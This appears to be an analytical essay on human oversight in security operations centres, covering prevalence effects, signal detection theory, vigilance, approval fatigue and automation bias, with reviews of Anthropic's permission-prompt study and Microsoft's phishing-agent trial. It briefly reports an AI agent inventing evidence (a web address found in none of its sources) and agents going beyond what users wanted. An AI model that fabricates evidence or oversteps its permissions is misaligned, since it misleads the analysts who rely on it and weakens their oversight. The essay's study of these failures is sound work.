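In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images.

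Expertise doesn't remove this effect. Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell tested specialists who read mammograms. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common.

Each kind of target also seems to have its own prevalence effect. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 27% of these and 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rare items, which may explain part of the gap. An analyst could likewise be good at spotting stolen passwords, which come up every week, but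 poor at spotting an employee who copies files for a competitor, which might happen once in three years.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested for the effect in computer security. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. The experiment was small, with 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), and each person in the 1% condition saw only three attacks.

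Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a "prevalence paradox". Better filters leave people fewer attacks to find, which makes them more likely to miss the ones that remain. The example team's system has this effect when it contains ten attacks a day by itself. The automation is still worth having because it stops those ten more reliably than a person would, but the team shouldn't expect its analysts to catch the remaining four at the same rate as before. Attackers could also exploit the effect by attacking less often.

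Both effects appeared together in an earlier experiment. In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues had 24 people watch a scrolling list of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes and press a key whenever the newest entry matched one already on the screen. The display changed 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of the changes produced a match, with six people in each of the four conditions.

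| Changes a minute | Share with a match | Detected, minutes 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |

Detection fell late in the watch in three of the four conditions. Rarity mattered only at the faster pace, where people found 77% of the common matches and 56% of the rare ones. At the slower pace they found, on average, about 89% of each. The difference between the two paces narrowly missed statistical significance, and with six people in each condition it is only weak evidence. If it is real, giving analysts more time would reduce the harm from rarity. But this task had an exact answer that a program could have found, and extra time may help less when the evidence is ambiguous.

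### Why a careful person misses rare attacks

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell attacks from harmless cases and how willing they are to call something an attack. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. The theory treats the evidence in each case as a single number. Attacks score higher on average than harmless cases, but the scores in each group vary, forming two bell curves that overlap. The person picks a cut-off and calls everything above it an attack.

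Let H be the share of attacks that the person flags and F the share of harmless cases flagged by mistake. The function z converts a share into a distance along a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Someone who flags 84% of attacks and 16% of harmless cases has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. Someone with a higher criterion is more reluctant to call a case an attack, which lowers both H and F.

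The best criterion depends on how common attacks are and on what the errors cost. If *p* is the share of cases that are attacks, it is

*c* = ln(β) / *d′*, where β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

Suppose a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful and sensitivity is 2. When half the cases are attacks, β is 1, the best criterion is 0, and the person catches 84% of the attacks. When one case in 60 is an attack, β is 59 and the best criterion is ln(59)/2, or about 2.04. At that criterion, the person catches only 15% of the attacks, even with the same eyesight, training and effort.

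The stricter criterion produces fewer errors overall. With a criterion of 0, an analyst who judged all of the example team's 240 daily exceptions would miss 0.6 attacks and raise 37 false alarms, for a total of about 38 errors. With the stricter criterion, the analyst would miss 3.4 attacks and raise 0.3 false alarms, for a total of fewer than 4. Some misses therefore result from a rational reluctance to raise alarms, and telling the analyst to be more careful would not prevent them.

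For a SOC the two errors rarely cost the same, and the result changes a great deal when a miss costs more.

| Share that are attacks | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 60 | 1 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 60 | 10 | 54% | 3% |
| 1 in 60 | 200 | 95% | 35% |

The third row uses the ratio of costs from the referral rule. At that ratio, an analyst with a sensitivity of 2 should catch only 54% of attacks, not the 80% assumed in the rule. Reaching 80% would take a sensitivity of about 2.9, or a miss that cost 43 times as much as a false alarm. The easier way to change the ratio is to reduce the cost of a false alarm. If flagging a case only means that a colleague looks at it again, the last row becomes realistic, although the colleague would then receive about 82 harmless cases a day.

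The consequences of a mistake may differ for the analyst and the organisation. People are quick to complain about wrongful containments but rarely about missed attacks, and an analyst judged by closed tickets also loses time on every case that stays open. That analyst has reason to use a stricter criterion than the organisation would choose.

People searching for rare targets behave partly as the theory predicts. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually lowers false alarms as well as detections, a sign of a stricter criterion. People also give up sooner on images that contain no target, so they may never look where a rare target is. Some misses are unrelated to a stricter criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that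 were present 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

### What changes during a watch

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about why detection falls as a watch goes on. The observer may become worse at telling targets from other events, become more reluctant to report them, or stop paying attention for a few seconds at a time and miss even obvious targets. What a SOC should do depends on the cause. A clearer display might make targets easier to distinguish, new instructions or incentives could make observers more willing to report them, and observers whose attention lapses need breaks or a different job.

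Klein and Feltmate trace the disagreement to two papers from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter and sensitivity stayed the same, while J. F. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. To reconcile such results, Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that measured sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, including many slow tasks.

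Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that measured sensitivity can fall when real sensitivity doesn't. Suppose an observer with a sensitivity of 3 starts with a criterion of 1 and later moves to 1.5. Detections fall from 69% to 50%, and false alarms fall from 0.6% to 0.1%. With only 100 harmless events in each period, the researcher may well record no false alarms in either. The researcher then sees fewer detections and no change in false alarms, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

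To get around this, Thomson and colleagues made false alarms more common. Their participants watched a stream of words and looked for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream included names of animals without four legs, which were easy to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and these lures, the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had not addressed much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

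Lapses produce a similar illusion. If an observer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 looks away for a fifth of the watch, detections fall from 84% to 67% and false alarms from 16% to 13%. The formulas then give a sensitivity of 1.6 and a criterion of 0.35, although neither has changed while the observer is looking.

Newer studies try to tell the three causes apart by varying the strength of the signal and plotting the chance of a report against it. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, lost sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top, because the observer misses some of even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to a larger data set in 2022 and found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna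 and colleagues, 2025) concludes that studies since 2021 support only the stricter criterion and lapses as robust causes.

That is probably the best reading of the evidence, but it isn't settled. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity in every task. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations in people who received no feedback and by 0.40 in those who did. The benefit of feedback suggests that motivation or attention accounted for much of the fall. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call the cause of the decrement a central question after more than 75 years.

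If changes in the observer's criterion for reporting a target explain much of the decline in detection, the vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect overlap. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies, which found that observers at first report more targets than there are, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. Training can create a false expectation of how common targets are. A new analyst who practises on exercises in which half the cases are attacks may start with a loose criterion and tighten it over the first weeks in the job, so that detection falls even without fatigue.

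### Approval fatigue

Software development offers a recent example of people checking an AI system's actions. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

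Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

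The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. That is about 5%, less than half their rate for dangerous commands overall. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. An organisation that keeps a person as a second line of defence usually hopes that the person will catch what the software misses, which these testers rarely did.

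Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the study can't separate sensitivity from criterion. If they refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, about 3% of the time, their sensitivity would be z(0.136) − z(0.03), or roughly 0.8, and their criterion roughly 1.5. With a sensitivity that low, even testers with a neutral criterion would catch only 65% of the dangerous commands and would refuse 35% of the harmless ones, so caution about false alarms can't be the whole explanation. Many testers may not have read the prompt, which would produce the same figures.

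The fall from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but it has other possible causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They had also seen 50 harmless commands in a row, which gave them good reason to expect another.

Ordinary use of Claude Code shows a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan is written in plain language and arrives at a natural pause, while a prompt may interrupt other work with a line of code. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, and a plan can be wrong in many more ways than a command to list the files in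 a folder. The two rates would therefore differ even if users read everything with equal care.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A team that adds an approval step after every mistake may end up with fewer real approvals.

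Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells the automated check and announced in the article that the check would become the default for many customers. It had earlier reported less favorable figures, with the check missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote at the time that replacing careful manual review with the check was arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

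The testers also had little at stake, because they weren't working on their own projects and deleting a database in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. Developers protecting their own code, or analysts whose job is to find attacks, would probably refuse more often. Some testers may have approved the command more out of deference than inattention, because they assumed the agent knew what it was doing.

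Approving commands also differs from passive watching. A permission prompt stops the work until someone answers, so the tester at least has to look at the screen. The example team's supervisor gets no prompt when the system closes an alert or isolates a laptop, and may never open the record of a wrong action and so miss it.

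## Agreeing with the system's verdict

A supervisor who opens the record of a closed alert usually sees the system's verdict before the evidence. Suppose the example team's system has dismissed a connection from the accountant's laptop with the note "harmless: the address belongs to the payroll supplier". One analyst agrees without looking further, because no such note has ever caused trouble. A second looks up the address, sees that somebody registered it yesterday, and agrees anyway. A third also agrees without looking further, but has previously checked several hundred such notes and found no mistakes.

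The first analyst shows automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has been reliable. The second shows automation bias, which means following a system's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. The third is relying on a good tool as the team intended when it bought it. The first and third behave identically today, but only the third has measured how often the system is wrong. The first is relying on the absence of complaints, which is weak evidence because a wrongly dismissed attack rarely produces one.

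As with approvals, researchers can't tell from a high rate of agreement whether people are checking, because nearly all the closures are right. They have to look at what people do when the system is wrong, and they usually have to introduce the errors themselves.

### Constant and varying reliability

The classic test of complacency used a simple flight simulation. Participants steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while an automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch the faults it missed. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 adults and 16 faults in every ten minutes. For some participants the routine always caught 14 of the 16, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

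People whose automated routine varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer, with no significant difference between high and low reliability. Someone who had to step in seven times every ten minutes was apparently no more alert than someone who had to step in twice. The constant group improved when the routine was switched off for the last 20 minutes, but didn't catch up.

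*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. The gap in fault detection between automation of constant and varying reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch, and they then caught the faults very efficiently. An analyst who works through the exception queue while also monitoring automatic closures is in the harder situation, because the two tasks compete for attention.

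The constant group paid less attention to the gauges but steered and managed fuel no better than the varying group. This is the best reason to call the result complacency and not a reasonable division of effort, even though the instructions told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel.

In their 2010 review of the later research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and doesn't go away with simple practice. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the system doesn't flag and to act on its advice when it is wrong. They argued that complacency and bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

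The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. In a SOC, disagreeing with a closure also takes extra work, because the analyst has to start an investigation, while agreeing may take one click.

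Some of this evidence may exaggerate the problem for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experiments that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias, or none.

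### Microsoft's phishing trial

Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) judge the suspicious emails that employees report, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft has an AI agent that sorts these reports. In a trial at Microsoft, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups and asked each analyst to judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

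The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons, and the emails it classified as malicious came first. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent had chosen it.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono introduced errors by changing some verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. Every queue contained one attack labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email labelled "malicious". The other 23 emails, four attacks and 19 harmless ones, were labelled correctly. The aware group learned beforehand that "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and "not malicious" ones about 95% correct. These rates matched their queues exactly. Analysts earned up to $85, depending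 on speed and accuracy, and a correct answer on an attack scored four times as much as one on a harmless email.

| Email | Agent's label | Called malicious by the aware group | Called malicious by the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Attack | Not malicious (planted error) | 54% | 83% |

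Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for controls. The same label also led them to raise far fewer false alarms on harmless emails.

The "malicious" label had no significant effect. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp such verdicts, and notes that the aware group spent about 50% longer than controls on malicious emails. But each analyst saw only one harmless email with that label. A 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference runs from roughly −13 to +25 points, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect.

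The percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 people in one group and 9 of 52 in the other, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 46 percentage points. The effect is very probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the results can't show whether about half the analysts always defer to the agent or all of them defer about half the time.

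Some of the misses may be due to the order of the emails, through the prevalence effect. In the aware group's queue, the planted miss always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while the controls saw attacks throughout. The blind group had the same order without the labels, so its results could help separate the effect of the order from that of the labels, but Bono doesn't report how many planted misses it caught.

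### Bias or good sense?

In signal detection terms, the controls' answers on the emails that the agent called harmless imply a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of −0.3, compared with about 1.2 and 0.5 for the aware group. The label therefore hardly affected how well analysts could tell attacks from harmless emails, but it made them want much stronger evidence before calling an email an attack. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on decision aids, where recommendations didn't improve people's sensitivity but did shift their criterion, in that case towards accepting weaker evidence.

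A stricter threshold can be right. The aware analysts knew that only one in 20 emails labelled harmless was an attack, and the scoring weighted a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. With a sensitivity of 1.3, the best criterion is therefore ln(19/4)/1.3, or about 1.2. An analyst who used it would catch 29% of the planted misses. The aware group caught 54%, so by the trial's own scoring they trusted the agent too little.

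A catch rate of about 54% would be best if a miss were ten times as harmful as a false alarm. But if flagging an email only means that a colleague takes a second look, a miss is likely to be much more than ten times as harmful, and missing 46% of the attacks is far too many. So the same behaviour can be automation bias in one SOC and justified reliance in another. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats all the analysts as one average person.

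### A sixfold gain, on conditions

In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of work. This figure is partly calculated. In the trial, the aware group read all 25 emails and took about as long as the controls. Bono then calculated what the rate would have been if the analysts had read only the emails that the agent flagged as malicious and the agent had closed the rest, which is how the product works. About 83% of the gain comes from not reading the closed emails, and the rest comes from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

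The figure of 6.5 is also based on the assumptions that 12% of reported emails are attacks and that the agent makes no mistakes. If 20% of the emails it flags are harmless, the gain falls to 5.0. If instead 20% of all reported emails are attacks, the gain falls to 4.0 because there are fewer harmless emails to skip. With both changes, it is 3.1. When 30% are attacks, the gain is between 2.0 and 2.6. In Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, the agent's accuracy was close to 80%, so 5.0 is a fairer estimate than 6.5.

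Attacks found per minute is also a generous measure, because it ignores the attacks that nobody finds. An agent that forwarded to analysts only the most obvious attack of the day would score very well. With a perfect agent, analysts would find 88% of all attacks, compared with 79% for the controls. With an agent that misses one attack in five, they would find 70%. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates this drop from the controls' rate at four percentage points, which isn't statistically significant, and concludes that the agent raises productivity without weakening protection. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss of several points.

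### Should anyone review what the system closed?

Bono recommends that people not review the emails that the agent calls harmless. Bono argues that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts, so their review adds little protection and takes a lot of time.

Analysts mostly agree with the system's verdicts, but their review can still catch many of its misses. The aware group caught 54% of the planted misses. If the agent misses one attack in five, having people also read the closed emails, with the verdicts showing, would raise the share of attacks found from 70% to about 81%.

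The cost in time is real, and the trial's figures give a rough idea of its size. Take 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them attacks, and an agent with 80% accuracy. The agent flags 118 emails, 94 of which are attacks, and closes 882, 24 of which are attacks. The table applies the aware group's detection rates and reading times to a review with the verdict showing, and the controls' to a review with the verdict hidden. (The published times per email are labelled as seconds, but they fit the published totals only as minutes.)

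| Review of the 882 closed emails | Attacks caught, of 24 | Harmless emails flagged | Hours of reading | Hours including a second look at everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 26 | 32 |
| Verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 | 48 |

Either kind of review takes about two and a half hours for each attack caught. That time is worth spending if a missed phishing email leads to a stolen account, but not if the only recipient was the person who reported it. A SOC can judge this for itself, and the answer doesn't depend on how often its analysts agree with the agent.

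The estimate probably overstates how well the reviewers perform. The planted misses were ordinary attacks with the wrong label, and the controls caught them as often as other attacks. The agent's own misses are likely to be emails that look harmless to people too. If reviewers caught half as many of those, each catch would take about five hours.

Reviewing the example team's closed alerts, by contrast, is not worthwhile. Only one in 2,748 is an attack, which is below the 1 in 1,600 needed to justify a review. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take 687 hours a day and catch at most one attack. Bono's recommendation is right for this team because attacks are so rare among its closed alerts. That reason doesn't apply to the phishing example, where one closed email in 37 is an attack.

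A team that never looks at closed cases can't know which situation it is in. The agent caught all 11 attacks in Microsoft's collection, but an agent that misses almost a quarter of attacks in the long run could also get a perfect score on so few. So even a team with good reason not to read every closed case needs to read a random sample. These reviews can catch attacks, and they also measure the agent's error rate, but only if the reviewers don't simply copy the agent's answer.

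### Hiding the verdict

The obvious way to stop reviewers from copying the system's verdict is to have them judge the case before seeing it. In the table, hiding the verdict catches seven more attacks than showing it, but produces 180 more false alarms and takes 16 more hours. The false alarms and hours per additional attack caught are about the same as for reviewing closed emails, so a team that thinks that review is worthwhile should probably hide the verdicts too.

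Hiding the label isn't enough, because a reviewer who receives a folder of closed cases already knows what the system decided and that almost none of them will be attacks. The team also has to mix in cases the system referred to a person, and remove the system's written reasons and any sorting by risk. The reviewer then loses any useful evidence the system gathered. A compromise is to show the records the system collected without its conclusion, but if the system searched in the wrong place, those records will be the wrong ones.

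Breast radiologists have more experience with this arrangement, since two of them usually read each mammogram in Europe. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers, who didn't know the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. The other 530 women they recalled turned out not to have cancer.

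Those figures show the value of a second reader, which is partly separate from the value of hiding the first reader's decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that readers who can't see the first decision recall more women and find more cancers than readers who can. It adds that a third reader who settles disagreements reduces the recalls and loses few of the cancers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that such blinding has had little research, and the latest European guidance makes no general recommendation on it.

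A second reader helps only by catching what the first one missed. Radiologists do this, but the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts rarely did. Hiding the system's verdict from the reviewer prevents copying, which is one cause of shared errors, but it doesn't help with an attack that looks harmless to both software and people.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Planted errors in a paid trial may not show how analysts treat an AI system they work with every day. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines daily use in the SOC of a large American university. Two doctoral students worked there as junior analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built an AI agent, the Companion, that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts the report. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them. Other analysts had access to it for the last four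 months, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets.

The analysts kept some or all of the Companion's text in 91% of the tickets, its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts didn't overtrust it, since they used its research and made up their own minds. The verdicts can be reconstructed from the published counts, and they show that when analysts changed the Companion's verdict, they almost always changed it in the same direction.

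| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one. They never overturned a verdict of harmless. This matches Microsoft's trial, where people questioned the agent more when it raised an alarm than when it judged something harmless.

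The analysts may well have been right every time. Of the 26 uncertain cases that they closed as harmless, 15 came from one detection rule, which fires when a computer uses a certain service to make itself reachable from the internet. University students do this routinely, which the Companion had no way to take into account. In the seven cases where the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was harmless, the researchers found one clear error by the Companion and six judgement calls. But nobody outside the SOC rechecked the tickets, so the study can't show whether any of the 38 harmless verdicts was wrong. If one of those cases was an attack, the study would still count it as a success, because the analyst and the Companion agreed.

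At first the Companion reported the results of its searches in words, and hardly anyone used it, because a language model can make up a result. One analyst reran every search by hand. Then the researchers added screenshots of the pages that the searches had returned, and use rose from about 1% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. A screenshot proves that a result is real, but not that the Companion ran the right searches. An analyst rerunning them by hand might have noticed that one was missing.

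The Companion once invented evidence, naming a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its sources. The analyst caught this by asking where the address came from. This was good supervision, but it is only one case. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

Two features of the study make its percentages hard to compare with Microsoft's. Use was voluntary, so analysts could use the Companion on tickets they expected it to handle well, which would raise the rate of agreement. The SOC's managers also gave access only to experienced analysts, because they were less likely to overlook its mistakes, which would lower the rate of careless agreement. There is no way to tell how far these effects cancel out. In addition, three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and by the end one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Without similar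 tickets done by hand for comparison, nobody can tell whether that analyst was checking less than before.

### Confident and wrong

Analysts' own sense of how well they have checked is a poor substitute for such a comparison. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a silent defect, one the tests didn't reveal, in the remaining two. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

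Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, and it hardly changed after they saw the results of their first three tasks. Time was a better guide to whether they had fixed it, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed.

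Few of the failures happened because people didn't check at all. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond running the required tests. In one task the agent's code was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would. In 23 tasks people made only general checks like the first two. In five others they looked for a specific problem that wasn't there, and in five more they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. A SOC that measures checking by how many records its analysts open would count all of these people as having checked.

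The most experienced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. These were short exercises with planted faults, and the share of people who found a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to other work.

Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task whose tests had failed, they fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the second figure comes from just six people. That figure also looks too low to be just a return to normal, since participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. Chance may account for part of the drop, or participants may have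 taken the correct task as a sign that the agent's problem was over.

If the effect is real, a SOC shouldn't expect much lasting benefit from its system's occasional obvious mistakes. The example team's system wrongly isolates about two machines a day, and the angry phone calls that follow may well make analysts more suspicious for a while, but the system correctly closes more than a thousand alerts between calls.

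## Taking over after long inactivity

An analyst who has agreed with the system's decisions for months may suddenly have to do its work. The software may crash, an intruder may switch it off, or a supervisor may halt it after a run of errors. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the difficulty of taking over from automation after a period of only watching it. The analyst may not know the current situation, such as which servers the IT department is moving this week or why the system isolated 12 laptops overnight. The analyst may also have lost skills, such as tracing a login by hand through three sets of records.

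Loss of skill and loss of situational awareness do not show while the automation works. An analyst who still has the skill can catch up with the situation in minutes or hours, but regaining a skill may take weeks, and analysts rarely have that long during an attack.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued from four premises that automation can enlarge the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove.

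1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including abnormal conditions.
2. Skill and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
3. Operators know the state of a plant because they have been controlling it, and anyone else needs time to build up that knowledge.
4. Taking over is harder than ordinary control, because something has usually gone wrong already.

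Bainbridge concludes that automation removes the practice and involvement that operators need for the tasks it leaves them. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training. Few managers who have just bought an automated SOC will have budgeted for this training.

The second and third premises are empirical. The first describes a habit of engineers that a company could choose to break, and the fourth is mostly reasoning about which cases end up with people. For the third, Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The original evidence for the second is weaker. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level while beginners overshot, which shows that practice matters but not how fast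 its benefits fade. A later review, cited in Gan and Gan (2026), *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, supports the premise. It found that unused skills decay, and that mental skills and those requiring accuracy decay faster than physical ones. Analysts' work is almost entirely mental, so their skills are likely to decay relatively quickly without use.

*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes earlier work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation.

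A further claim by Bainbridge seems too strong for security work, because checking a conclusion can be much easier than reaching it. She argues that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the monitor has "an impossible task". But an analyst who can't repeat a search through a million log entries can still look up in seconds when somebody registered a web address. The claim holds better for alerts that the system closed because it found nothing, since confirming that means searching again.

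It is partly open whether the rest of the argument applies to offices as well as plants. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and noted that this research is mostly about physical control tasks, often in emergencies. They expect office workers to lose knowledge of an automated process too, but offer this as a proposition for others to test.

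### Does more automation make takeover harder?

Gan and Gan credit a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris with separating awareness of the situation from practised skill. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, and had different amounts of control over its decisions. When the system then failed, people who had worked with more automation knew less about the situation and took longer to decide. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people receiving information passively instead of working with it. A laboratory session is too short for anyone to lose a skill, so the experiment isolates the loss of awareness.

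In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

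| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
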